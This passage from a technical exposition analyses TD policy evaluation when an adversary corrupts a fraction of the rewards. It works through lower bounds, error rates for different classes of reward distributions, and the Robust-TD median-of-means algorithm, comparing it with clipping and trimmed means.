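At ε = 1/2, the probability ε/(1−ε) reaches 1. Process 1 then gives a reward of *a* every day, and the adversary reports −*a* on half the days. In process 2 the signs are reversed. The clean rewards have no variance, so bounding the variance does not bound *a*. In both processes, half the records show *a* and half show −*a*, so the records don't indicate which value is genuine.

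Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, find the same behaviour under strong contamination. They prove a lower bound proportional to √(ε/(1−2ε)) and give an efficient algorithm that matches it up to a constant factor for every ε below 1/2. They explain this behaviour by the overlap between distributions, since the means of two distributions can be farther apart when the distributions share less probability, and close to ε = 1/2 they need to share almost none.

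Maity and Mitra assume that every mean reward lies between −r̄ and r̄, which keeps the error finite. If the learner knows r̄, it can always answer 0 and be wrong by at most r̄/(1−γ). The construction still works with a smaller a, and the forced error becomes min{r̄, ρ√(ε/(1−2ε))}/(1−γ). In the example with ε = 0.01, this changes the forced error only if r̄ is below about 0.1.

### Testing the premises

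The error is permanent because ε stays constant as the records accumulate. If the adversary corrupted only about five rewards in total, so that ε = 5/T, the bound would fall as 1/√T, like ordinary sampling error. If ε = 1/√T, the bound would fall more slowly, as T^(−1/4). At T = 100 million and ρ = 1, it would still be about 0.01 for the mean reward, while the sampling error would be about 0.0001.

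The error is unavoidable only if the learner can't rule out noise in the clean rewards. If the learner knows that the rewards are noiseless, the median gives the exact answer. Without that knowledge, the learner can't distinguish between two machines. The first pays 0 every day, but an adversary reports 10 on 1% of days. The second really pays 10 on about 1% of days, but the adversary reports 0 whenever it can. Both produce records with 1% tens and 99% zeros. For γ = 0.9, the first machine is worth 0 and the second about 1.01. The median is right for the first machine and off by about 1.01 for the second, and any estimate is off by at least about 0.505 for one of them.

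The third premise is that the learner knows nothing about the spread of the clean rewards except a bound on their variance. This allows a clean reward of 10 even when the standard deviation is at most 1. Stronger assumptions shrink the error, to order ε for normally distributed rewards. Without the variance bound, ρ can be arbitrarily large, and so can the forced error. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) faced this problem in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*. They did not assume that rewards have a finite mean or variance, so they looked for the option with the highest median. In policy evaluation, the median can't replace the mean, because the value of a policy is by definition a sum of expected rewards.

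The attack must also be free to differ between the processes. If Q₁ and Q₂ were the same distribution, identical records would imply identical clean rewards, and the proof would fail. In Theorem 4, Maity and Mitra write the class of processes as M(ε, ρ, Q) and take the worst case over value functions in that class, which could suggest that Q is fixed in advance. If Q were fixed, the theorem would be false. For example, if the learner knew that every false reward was 0, the observed mean would be (1−ε)R, so the learner could divide the average record by 1−ε to get an estimate that converges to R. The proof uses two different attacks, so the worst case has to include the choice of Q. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* makes this explicit by defining its class over all parameters and all contaminating distributions.

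The reading with a free Q is also the sensible one, because an adversary who wants to mislead the learner can choose its attack after seeing which machine it faces and doesn't have to reveal its choice.

### Is the hard example artificial?

Few real machines pay exactly 0 or ρ/√ε, and the payments' dependence on ε may seem suspicious. If the bound held only because of these two features, a practitioner could reasonably ignore it.

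The odd payments turn out to be inessential. Take any clean distribution D with mean μ and variance s² below ρ², for example normally distributed payments. Build a twin that pays according to D most of the time but, with probability ε/(1−ε), pays a jackpot b instead. When the machine is the original, the adversary reports b on corrupted days. When it is the twin, the adversary reports ordinary payments drawn from D. In both cases the records follow D with probability 1−ε and show b with probability ε. The jackpot can be large enough to separate the two values by at least

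√(ε/(1−2ε)) · √(ρ²−s²)/(1−γ)

without taking the twin's variance above ρ². This is again a calculation made here, and it assumes that the twin's mean stays within r̄.

Let the ordinary payments have standard deviation 0.6, with ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. A jackpot of about 8 above the mean then makes the twin worth 0.81 more than the original, so every algorithm is off by at least 0.40 on one of them, with probability at least 1/2. The learner sees an ordinary machine that pays an unusually large amount about once in a hundred days, and cannot tell from the records whether those payments are genuine. Every machine whose variance is below the known limit has such a twin.

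For a machine at the variance limit, a lower bound can also be proved from the machine's own largest payments. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) considers a strong adversary that may change a fraction η of the sample. The adversary picks a cut-off that payments exceed with probability η/2 and lowers every larger payment to that cut-off. The corrupted data look exactly like clean data from a machine that caps its payments at the cut-off. The two machines' means differ by the average excess over the cut-off, so each distribution has a lower bound that depends on its own tail. If the payments are exponentially distributed with mean 1 and η = 0.01, the means differ by 0.005 and the values by 0.05. This is far less than 1.01, because exponential payments are rarely very large.

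The complaint about the dependence on ε is fairer. For a fixed machine, the harm usually falls faster than √ε as ε shrinks. If the learner knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, an adversary with ε = 0.0001 can create a gap of at most about 0.002 between two mean rewards. With unlimited data, the learner can keep the value error to about 0.01 at γ = 0.9, while the bound based on variance alone is 0.1. The rate √ε therefore describes what a learner can guarantee over the whole class of machines, and it may be pessimistic for any single one.

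This doesn't weaken the theorem, which fixes ε before anyone chooses the processes. The class contains a bad pair for ε = 0.01 and a different bad pair for ε = 0.0001, and a learner who knows only ρ cannot rule out either. For a given ε, the same pair works for every amount of data T. In lower bounds for clean data, the two processes usually have to move closer together as T grows, because otherwise the learner could use the extra data to tell them apart.

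A learner can still sometimes tell from the recorded rewards that a case is milder than the worst one. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 exactly. Horowitz and Manski's method, which bounds the mean by discarding the top or bottom 1% of the records, then places the true mean reward within 0.027 of the observed average. At γ = 0.9, the value is therefore within 0.27 of the naive estimate, about a quarter of the worst-case error. This bound requires no assumption about the shape of the clean distribution.

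## How the size of the error depends on the clean rewards

The lower bound so far assumes a learner who knows only that the clean rewards have variance at most ρ². Learners often know more, for example that the rewards lie in a fixed range, follow a normal distribution or do not vary at all. Each such fact rules out some of the pairs of machines that an adversary could make look alike. The error that remains depends on how far apart the other pairs can be.

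### Which machines an adversary can make look alike

Let D₁ and D₂ be the clean reward distributions of two machines, with total variation distance t, and let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the probabilities they give to a reward x. Over the rewards where d₂(x) is larger than d₁(x), the differences d₂(x) − d₁(x) add up to t. Since d₁(x) adds up to 1 over all x, max{d₁(x), d₂(x)} adds up to 1 + t.

The adversary wants the records to contain (1−ε)·max{d₁(x), d₂(x)} whichever machine is running. That requires a total probability of (1−ε)(1+t), which fits within 1 exactly when

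t ≤ ε/(1−ε).

On machine 1 the clean rewards already supply (1−ε)d₁(x), so the adversary only has to add what is missing, and likewise on machine 2:

εQ₁(x) = (1−ε)·max{d₂(x) − d₁(x), 0} + u·F(x),

εQ₂(x) = (1−ε)·max{d₁(x) − d₂(x), 0} + u·F(x).

Here u = ε − (1−ε)t is the probability left over, and F is any distribution, the same in both lines. Each right-hand side adds up to (1−ε)t + u = ε, so Q₁ and Q₂ are probability distributions. In both cases the records follow (1−ε)·max{d₁, d₂} + uF, so nobody can tell the machines apart. The proof in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* uses essentially this construction.

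For example, suppose machine 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 and machine 2 with probability 0.51, and both give 0 otherwise. The distance between their reward distributions is 0.01, just under the threshold of 0.0101 for ε = 0.01. In the records it corrupts, the adversary reports almost only 1s for machine 1 and almost only 0s for machine 2, so about 50.5% of the records for each machine are 1s.

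The threshold is exact. If two machines produce the same records, then (1−ε)(D₁ − D₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁). The distance between any two distributions is at most 1, so the distance between D₁ and D₂ is at most ε/(1−ε).

An adversary that can delete clean rewards as well as add false ones can hide larger differences between D₁ and D₂. In Chen, Sridharan and Steurer's argument, the adversary makes the recorded rewards follow the average of D₁ and D₂, which is within ε of each whenever the two are at most 2ε apart. For ε = 0.01, being able to delete rewards raises the largest difference it can hide from 0.0101 to 0.02.

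### The modulus of continuity

For a given class of clean distributions, the modulus of continuity ω(ε) is the largest difference between the means of two members whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε). *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) traces the idea to 1991 work by David Donoho and Richard Liu and a 1994 paper by Donoho.

If two machines look alike and their means differ by ω(ε), any answer misses at least one mean by ω(ε)/2 or more. In the other direction, a learner with unlimited records can again answer with the midpoint of the compatible means, provided that it knows ε and the class and that the adversary's distribution stays fixed. Any two compatible clean distributions are within the threshold, so the midpoint is never off by more than ω(ε)/2. For the one-state machine, the smallest value error that a learner can guarantee is therefore

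ω(ε)/(2(1−γ)).

With finite data, sampling error enters too. Theorem 5.1 of *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, by Mengjie Chen, Chao Gao and Zhao Ren, covers any parameter and any measure of error. Let M(0) be an error that every algorithm suffers on some problem in the class, with at least a fixed probability, when the data are clean. Under Huber contamination, every algorithm then suffers an error of at least a constant times

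max{M(0), ω(ε)}

on some problem, again with at least a fixed probability. The M(0) part holds because an adversary can simply draw its false rewards from the clean distribution, which leaves the clean problem unchanged. The ω(ε) part comes from a pair of machines that look alike. (The paper measures squared errors, so a rate that it writes as ε² is an error of order ε here.)

Chen, Gao and Ren also use the theorem to find how much corruption is harmless, meaning the largest ε at which ω(ε) is no bigger than M(0). For normal rewards, the corruption error is of order ε and the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so about √n false records among n are harmless, or about 100 among 10,000. If the learner knows only the variance, the corruption error is of order √ε, and only about one false record is harmless, however large n is.

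The modulus depends on both the class and the measure of error. Bateni and Dalalyan study how well one can estimate a list of proportions, such as the vote shares in a poll where some people hide their opinion. The unavoidable error is of order ε in total variation distance but of order √ε in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the proportions. For example, proportions of 0 and 0.01 differ by 0.01, but their square roots differ by 0.1. In one experiment, they estimated the distribution of Dumas's sentence lengths from a sample contaminated with sentences by Zola. The Hellinger error grew roughly in proportion to ε, because Zola's sentences are not the worst possible contamination. In policy evaluation, the value depends linearly on the mean rewards, so the relevant measure is the difference between means.

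### When an algorithm matches the bound

A lower bound is more informative the closer the best algorithm comes to it. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) give a general method whose error matches their lower bound when the goal is to estimate the clean distribution in total variation distance.

The method uses a test to choose between two candidate distributions. The test finds the set of rewards that the first candidate makes more likely than the second, counts how often the records fall in it, and chooses the candidate whose predicted frequency is closer to the observed one. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.6, and ε = 0.01. Whatever the adversary does, the long-run frequency of 1s lies between 0.495 and 0.505 on the first machine and between 0.594 and 0.604 on the second. For 5,000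 records, the bound on the sum of the test's two error probabilities is less than one in a million. The full method runs this test on every pair from a finite list of candidates and picks the one that loses least often. It does not require the value of ε, which cannot be estimated when the adversary's distribution is unrestricted.

This determines the size of the error whenever a small change in the distribution causes a proportionally small change in the quantity being estimated. Normal rewards with known variance and means in a known range satisfy this condition. Rewards with only a variance bound do not. For example, a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 changes the distribution by 0.01 but the mean by 0.1.

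Chen, Gao and Ren left the general treatment of such cases open but worked out one example, in which a whole curve is estimated and the error is the largest gap between the estimate and the true curve. This error is of order ε^(2β/(2β+1)), where β measures the smoothness of the curve. For β = 1, the order is ε^(2/3). An estimator built from medians attains this rate.

For the mean of a single reward distribution, known estimators match the lower bound for each class of distributions up to a constant factor. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* reports that the median does so for normal data, and that the trimmed mean, which averages the data after discarding extreme values, does so for distributions with tails like the normal distribution's and for distributions with bounded variance.

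### Noiseless rewards

If a state always gives the same reward, its clean distribution puts all its probability on one number. Two such distributions with different rewards are at distance 1, which is greater than ε/(1−ε) for every ε below 1/2. No adversary can make them look alike, so ω(ε) = 0.

The median achieves this zero error once a state has been visited often enough that most of its records are genuine, because genuine records all equal the state's mean reward. Maity and Mitra point out in their Q-learning paper that Q-learning can then proceed as if the data were clean, without the extra error of order √ε.

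The number of visits needed depends on ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half of n records are false is at most exp(−2n(1/2−ε)²). For ε = 0.4 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For ε = 0.49, the same bound requires 100,000 records. For ε = 0.01, the probability that at least half of ten records are false is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Maity and Mitra explain that exact recovery is consistent with their lower bound because the bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean rewards, which is zero here.

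The error is small if the learner knows that the clean rewards of a state never differ from each other by more than a small amount w. Two machines that look alike must have at least one possible reward in common, so all the rewards of both lie within w of it. The machines differ in at most a fraction ε/(1−ε) of their probability, and those parts are at most 2w apart on average. Their means therefore differ by at most 2wε/(1−ε), and the learner can guarantee an error of at most wε/(1−ε) in the mean reward. With w = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value error is about 0.01.

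### Rewards in a known range and normal rewards

Now let the rewards lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Moving a probability of t from one place to another changes the mean by at most t, and moving it from 0 to 1 changes the mean by exactly t. The modulus is therefore ε/(1−ε), and the unavoidable error in the mean reward is

ε/(2(1−ε)).

For ε = 0.01 this is 0.00505, which gives a value error of about 0.05 at γ = 0.9. If the range has width 5, the error is five times as large.

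Ordinary averaging is nearly good enough here. The learner can detect false rewards outside the range, and those inside it can move the average by at most ε, so the value error from corruption is at most 0.1. A learner who knows ε can halve this error. If m is the long-run average of the records, the true mean lies between (m−ε)/(1−ε) and m/(1−ε), and the midpoint of this interval attains the bound. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that no estimator improves on the sample mean by more than a constant factor for their bounded data, even if the statistician knows ε.

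Normal rewards have no bounds, yet the error is still of order ε. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance h apart have total variation distance 2Φ(h/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this equal to ε/(1−ε) gives half the modulus:

h/2 = σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))) ≈ 1.25·σε for small ε.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the unavoidable error in the mean is 0.0127, and the value error at γ = 0.9 is about 0.13.

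The median attains this exactly in the long run. The adversary does the most harm by putting all its false rewards on one side, say far above the mean. The median then settles z standard deviations above the mean, where (1−ε)Φ(z) = 1/2 because half of all records lie below the median. Solving for z gives the same formula. Making these false rewards even larger does not move the median further.

The learner needs more data to reach a smaller corruption error. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the median's error is of order ε with high probability once the number of records reaches order 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that means tens of thousands of records, whereas if only the variance is bounded, sampling error stops mattering after a few hundred.

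### How the tails set the rate

A learner who knows that the rewards are exactly normal knows how often extreme rewards should occur, and can recognise a surplus. If the learner knows only that the rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution, a machine's rewards may have a full upper tail and no lower tail, or the reverse. The adversary can then add the missing tail, and the learner cannot tell which one was added.

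Machine 1 pays amounts drawn from a standard normal distribution, but pays 0 in place of the bottom fraction t = ε/(1−ε) of draws. Machine 2 instead pays 0 in place of the top fraction t. Their payment distributions are at total variation distance t, so an adversary can make the machines look alike. At ε = 0.01 their means are 0.027 and −0.027, which forces a value error of at least 0.27 at γ = 0.9, about twice the figure for normal rewards.

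When ε is small, the top fraction ε of a normal distribution begins about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations above the mean, so moving a fraction ε of the probability that far changes the mean by about ε√(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives the same rate, ε√log(1/ε), as optimal up to constants. The factor √log(1/ε) grows slowly as ε shrinks, from 2.1 at ε = 0.01 to 3.7 at ε = 0.000001.

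Heavier tails allow larger jumps. Suppose the learner knows that the k-th central moment, the average of |reward − mean|ᵏ, is at most σᵏ. For k = 2 this is a bound on the variance. A payment at distance b from the mean that occurs with probability ε contributes about εbᵏ to this average, so b can be as large as σ/ε^(1/k). The payment then moves the mean by

εb = σε^(1−1/k).

No arrangement does better by more than a constant factor. The argument is the same as for finite variance, except that it uses Hölder's inequality instead of Cauchy–Schwarz to show that removing a fraction t of such a distribution moves its mean by at most σt^(1−1/k)/(1−t).

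The exponent is 1/2 for k = 2 and 3/4 for k = 4, and it approaches 1 as k grows. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) lists √ε and ε^(3/4) as the optimal rates for second and fourth moments under Huber contamination. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) gives the general exponent for high-dimensional data under a somewhat stronger moment condition.

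If the only assumption is that the clean rewards have a finite mean, the error is unbounded, because a rare clean reward can have any size b.

Such a class can be much easier to learn from clean data than from corrupted data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives an example in which each distribution has exactly one value that occurs with positive probability. That probability is ε, and the value is the mean. With clean data, the learner waits until some number appears twice, and that number is exactly the mean. An adversary that can replace a fraction ε of the sample can remove the repeats, which leaves no information about the mean.

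### The classes compared

The table gives the unavoidable value error of the one-state machine at γ = 0.9 with unlimited data. "At least" marks figures calculated from one pair of machines; a better pair might give a larger error.

| What the learner knows about the clean rewards | Error in the mean reward | Value error, ε = 0.01 | Value error, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are noiseless | 0 for ε < 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
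| They lie between 0 and 1 | order ε | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| They are normal with variance 1 | order ε | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| Their tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal | order ε√log(1/ε) | at least 0.27 | at least 0.0040 |
| Their fourth central moment is at most 3, as for a standard normal | order ε^(3/4) | at least 0.42 | at least 0.013 |
| Their variance is at most 1 | order √ε | 1.01 | 0.10 |
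| Their mean is finite | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The error in the second row is smaller partly because of the rewards' scale, since rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. Rewards between −1 and 1 can have variance 1, but their error at ε = 0.01 is 0.10, which is still a tenth of the error under the variance bound.

The classes differ more as corruption becomes rarer. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces the error a hundredfold for bounded or normal rewards but only tenfold under the variance bound. Whether it is worth spending money to catch false records could therefore depend heavily on the class of rewards.

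### Choosing a class

The unavoidable error depends on the class of clean rewards assumed. The bound of order ρ√ε/(1−γ) applies to a learner who knows only ρ. For rewards between 0 and 1, ρ is at most 1/2, and the sharp form of that bound gives a value error of about 0.5 at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, but a learner who also uses the range can guarantee an error of at most 0.05.

Knowing the class of distributions helps only if the algorithm uses that knowledge. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) notes that the error guarantee for median of means stays at order √ε even for normal data. The guarantee for the filtering algorithm in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* also stays at order √ε for distributions with bounded fourth moments, although ε^(3/4) is possible.

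Assuming the narrowest class that seems plausible is risky, because the learner cannot confirm from the records that the clean rewards belong to it. Suppose a machine pays normally distributed amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 on 99% of days, and 8 on the other 1%. Its true mean reward is 0.08 and its variance is about 0.88. A learner who assumes that the clean rewards are normal treats the 8s as false and reports the median, which is about 0.006. At γ = 0.9 the value estimate is then 0.74 too low, even though no records were corrupted.

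## Algorithms that come close to the lower bound

In the one-state machine, a learner who knows the exact distribution of the records can match the lower bound of order ρ√ε/(1−γ). Maity and Mitra designed the Robust-TD algorithm for the setting found in practice, where the data are finite, there are many states, and successive records depend on each other. Its error is of order √ε, like the lower bound, but the other factors match only in some cases.

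### Where false rewards enter the update

The TD(0) update has the form

θ ← θ + α(Aₜθ + bₜ).

The matrix Aₜ depends only on γ and the features of the current and next states. The adversary can change only the vector bₜ = rₜφ(sₜ), because it contains the reward. Robust-TD keeps Aₜ and replaces bₜ with b̂ₜ, which uses all the rewards so far to estimate the long-run average b̄ = Σ π(s)φ(s)R(s). In the one-state machine, b̄ is the mean reward R, and the update moves θ towards b̂ₜ/(1−γ).

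Robust-TD estimates each of the K components of b̄ separately. For component i, it multiplies every recorded reward by the i-th feature of the state in which the reward occurred. If the process has settled into its long-run distribution, the product for an uncorrupted reward has mean b̄ᵢ. Maity and Mitra also considered two simpler ways to estimate b̄. Estimating R(s) and π(s) for every state would require memory that grows with the number of states, which the features are meant to prevent. Computing one robust average of all the rewards would estimate Σ π(s)R(s), which leaves out the features.

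At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It records the state, the reward and the next state.
2. During an initial burn-in period, it leaves θ at its starting value.
3. After the burn-in, it estimates each component of b̄ from all the products so far.
4. If the resulting vector b̂ₜ is longer than a threshold, it sets b̂ₜ to zero.
5. It updates θ ← θ + α(Aₜθ + b̂ₜ).

### How grouping produces an error of order √ε

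The estimator in step 3 is a median of means adapted to correlated data. It keeps every τ-th of the N samples, which leaves about n = N/τ. It then takes the median of L group averages, where L is about 12εn plus a term that depends on the permitted failure probability.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, and ignore the extra groups, which leaves 1,200 groups of eight samples each. About 100 samples are false, and each can spoil only one group, so at least 1,100 groups are clean. If a clean sample has standard deviation σ, the average of eight has standard deviation σ/√8, or about 0.35σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, a clean group's average is more than two of these standard deviations, or about 0.71σ, above the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that high only if at least 600 group averages are, including at least 500 from clean groups. The expected number of such clean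 groups is at most about 275, so this practically never happens. The same is true for errors below the mean, so the estimate is almost always within about 0.71σ of the mean.

Each group contains about 1/(12ε) samples, so its average has standard deviation σ√(12ε). More data adds groups without making them larger, so the error stops shrinking at order √ε.

The group size is a compromise between resisting corruption and staying close to the mean. If the example had fewer than 200 groups, the 100 false samples could spoil more than half of them, and the adversary would control the median. With one sample per group, the estimator would be the ordinary median, which can be far from the mean. For exponentially distributed payments with mean 1, the median is 0.69, but the median of averages of eight payments is 0.96.

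Theorem 2 of the paper gives the guarantee. Suppose the process starts in its long-run distribution, the mean of a clean sample in any state lies between −ψ and ψ, and its variance around that mean is at most ρ². If N ≥ 4Lτ, then with probability at least 1−δ the estimate differs from the true mean by at most

C · max{ψ, ρ} · ( √ε + √(τ log(N/δ)/N) ),

where C is a constant.

Lugosi and Mendelson cite earlier work on median-of-means estimators under contamination, by Lecué and Lerasle and by Minsker among others, although Maity and Mitra present the robustness of median of means to corruption as apparently new. Their Theorem 2 adds the case of correlated data.

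### Handling correlation and corruption together

The proof first shows that the retained samples can be treated as independent. The mixing time τ_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, wherever the process started. After ℓ mixing times, the distance is at most 2^(−ℓ). With a gap of about log₂(6N/δ) mixing times between retained samples, a technique called coupling can pair the retained states with a sequence of independent states so that the two sequences are identical except with probability at most δ/6.

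The number of false samples is random, but Bernstein's inequality shows that, with high probability, they contaminate at most one eighth of the groups. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that any one clean group is far off, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how many clean groups are far off. Since the number of clean groups is also random, Maity and Mitra apply Hoeffding's inequality separately for each possible number and add up the probabilities.

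The guarantee requires a lot of data because the gap between retained samples is large. For τ_mix = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the condition N ≥ 4Lτ first holds at about two million records. At that point the gap is 151, the estimator uses only about 13,000 records, and the extra groups have reduced the group size from eight to four.

The threshold in step 4 limits the error when the estimator fails. Theorem 2 allows a small probability of failure, and a false reward can be any size, so a single failure could make the average squared error very large. The learner knows that every mean reward lies between −r̄ and r̄, so the vector b̄ has length at most r̄, and the learner can discard a much longer estimate. The threshold is S plus an allowance for estimation error, where S = max{1, r̄, ρ}. The allowance shrinks over time to a constant times S√(Kε). It must be large enough that the algorithm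 doesn't often reject good estimates, but small enough that rare failures don't dominate the error.

### The guarantee for Robust-TD

Theorem 3 assumes that the process can reach every state from every other, doesn't follow a fixed cycle and starts in its long-run distribution. The step size is α = 4 log(T)/(ω(1−γ)T), and the burn-in lasts for a constant times τ_mix·log²(KT) steps. For sufficiently large T,

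E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ Õ( τ̄S₀²G/T ) + O( εS²G ), with G = K/(ω²(1−γ)²).

O hides constant factors and Õ also hides logarithmic ones. τ̄ is the larger of two mixing times, and S₀ is the largest of S, ‖θ*‖ and the length of the initial weights. The factors K and ω depend on the number of features and how well the visited states cover them. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, the estimated value of any state under θ_T differs from its estimate under θ* by at most ‖θ_T − θ*‖.

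For ε = 0, the bound agrees with known results for ordinary TD(0) up to logarithmic factors. For ε > 0, it does not depend on the size of the false rewards. In the one-state machine, K = ω = 1, so the square root of the corruption term is of order S√ε/(1−γ). This matches the lower bound up to a constant if ρ is at least max(1, r̄).

The proof of Theorem 3 tracks the squared distance from θ* over one update. The average update moves θ towards θ* at a rate of at least β = ω(1−γ), but the differences between Aₜ and its long-run average Ā, and between b̂ₜ and b̄, work against this. These two disturbances interact, because an error in b̂ₜ changes θ, and the disturbance from Aₜ grows with θ. Since the threshold limits the length of b̂ₜ, θ cannot move far within one mixing time. Maity and Mitra can therefore replace the current θ with its value one mixing time earlier, which is almost independent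 of Aₜ, and this adds only a small error.

In the long run, the expected squared distance d from θ* changes with each update by at most

−(αβ/2)·d + (α/β)·cεKS², where c is a constant.

The two terms cancel at d = 2cεKS²/β². This gives the corruption term in the theorem, including its factor of 1/(1−γ)².

### How close in numbers

Guarantees of the same order can differ by large constant factors, so the table compares them for the one-state machine with ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9, ρ = r̄ = 1 and unlimited data.

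| Method or bound | Value error |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | at most 10 |
| Median of means, with the constants in the proof of Theorem 2 | at most 19.6 |
| Median of means with groups of eight, calculated directly | at most 3.8 |
| Average of rewards clipped to between −7.07 and 7.07 | at most 1.56 |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | at least 1.01 |

The second row comes from tracking the constants through the proof, which bounds the error in the mean by 4√2·√12·√ε ≈ 19.6√ε. Always answering 0 gives a better guarantee unless ε is below about 0.0026. The third row shows that the looseness comes from the proof rather than the estimator. When ε = 0.01, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a false reward, so a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the error in the mean to 0.38.

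The fourth row shows a simpler method that Maity and Mitra do not analyse. The learner clips the rewards, replacing any value outside [−b, b] with the nearest endpoint. Let m² = r̄² + ρ², which is at least the average squared clean reward. Clipping changes the clean mean by at most m²/(4b), and the false rewards change the observed mean by at most ε(b + m). Choosing b = m/(2√ε) keeps the total error in the mean reward to at most m(√ε + ε).

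Clipping also works with many states. If the adversary's distribution in each state stays the same, tabular TD(0) with clipped rewards converges to within m(√ε + ε)/(1−γ) of the true values. So clipping achieves an error of order √ε if the learner knows r̄ and ρ, which Robust-TD also requires. However, the limit for clipping depends on r̄. In the one-state machine, the directly calculated limit for median of means depends only on ρ, so for r̄ = 100 and ρ = 1 it is still 3.8, while the limit for clipping is about 110.

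### What the simulations show

Maity and Mitra tested Robust-TD on the synthetic process they had used for TD(0), with the same false reward of 100/ε but with normal noise of variance 1 added to the clean rewards. For each corruption level they tried, the mean squared error over ten trials settled close to zero. In another experiment, they fixed ε at 0.01 and set the noise variance to 1, 2.5 and 5. The error settled at a level that depended on the variance.

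These results show that Robust-TD withstands an attack that ruins TD(0), but they cannot test the lower bound, because an algorithm can do well on any single problem without contradicting it. The simulated attack is also easier to withstand than the one in the lower-bound proof. At ε = 0.01 its false reward is 10,000, far beyond anything the clean process produces, while the proof's attack uses rewards of ±10 that could be genuine. The remaining error is hard to interpret too, because the constant step size of 0.1 causes some fluctuation even when the data are clean.

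### Trimmed means and lighter tails

Lugosi and Mendelson analysed a version of the trimmed mean, another robust estimator. It splits the data in half and uses one half to choose a lower and an upper cut-off. In the other half, it moves every value outside the cut-offs to the nearest cut-off, then averages all the values in that half. With plenty of data and ε = 0.01, the cut-offs are the 8th and 92nd percentiles.

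Because the variance is finite, these cut-offs lie within order σ/√ε of the mean. False values make up a fraction ε of the data, so they can move the average by at most order σ√ε. Capping the genuine values shifts the average by about the same amount. The estimator needs only an upper limit on the corruption fraction, although an overestimate weakens the guarantee.

For strong contamination, de Juan and Mazuelas compared this estimator with median of means:

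| Clean data | Best possible order | Median of means, with groups chosen for the class | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Normal | ε | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in the group size M. If the clean distribution is lopsided, the median of the group averages differs from the mean by order 1/M. False samples shift the median by order ε√M, because each false sample spoils more data when groups are larger. The two errors balance when M is about ε^(−2/3), and both are then of order ε^(2/3).

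Robust-TD uses groups of size about 1/(12ε) for every reward distribution. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that with groups of this order, an attack can cause an error of order √ε for any clean distribution with a finite third moment, if ε is small enough. For normal rewards at ε = 0.01, false rewards can shift the estimated mean by 0.037 standard deviations, about three times the unavoidable error of 0.0127. At ε = 0.0001, the shift is about thirty times the unavoidable error. A trimmed mean would adapt to the lighter tails without being retuned. Maity and Mitra show in a later paper on Q-learning that coupling can make the trimmed mean work with correlated data too.

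### Heavy tails without an adversary

Cayci and Eryilmaz studied TD learning with heavy-tailed rewards but no corruption. According to Maity and Mitra, the analysis relies on a strong assumption that the features can represent the value function, and the algorithm repeatedly projects the weights back into a bounded set. Robust-TD requires neither this assumption nor the projection.

If all rewards are genuine, a learner can raise its clipping level b as it collects data, and the bias from clipping, which is at most m²/(4b), shrinks to zero. With corruption, raising b also lets in larger false rewards, whose effect grows as εb. The learner therefore has to stop raising b at order m/√ε, and some error remains however much data it collects.

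### Noiseless rewards and large ε

The lower bound is zero when the clean rewards are noiseless, but the guarantee for Robust-TD is not, because it is proportional to S, which is at least 1. This difference comes at least partly from the algorithm itself. Robust-TD combines samples from all states before taking the median, so its samples vary even if the rewards in each state do not.

Suppose the process is in state A with probability 0.3 and in state B otherwise at every step, independently of the past. The reward is always 1 in A and 0 in B. For state A, each sample is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.3. The average of eight samples is a multiple of 1/8, and at ε = 0.01 the median of these averages converges to 0.25 whatever the adversary reports, even if it never acts. With γ = 0.9, the estimated values are about 3.08 for A and 2.25 for B, instead of the true 3.7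 and 2.7. Taking the median reward in each state separately would give the exact values.

A learner with a table of states can avoid this problem by estimating each state's mean reward separately. The algorithm in Maity and Mitra's later Q-learning paper does this with trimmed means, and one version does not require known limits on the rewards. When each state has only one action, this algorithm also evaluates a policy. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adapts the trimmed mean to Huber contamination, where the number of false samples is random. The adversary in that paper can corrupt states as well as rewards.

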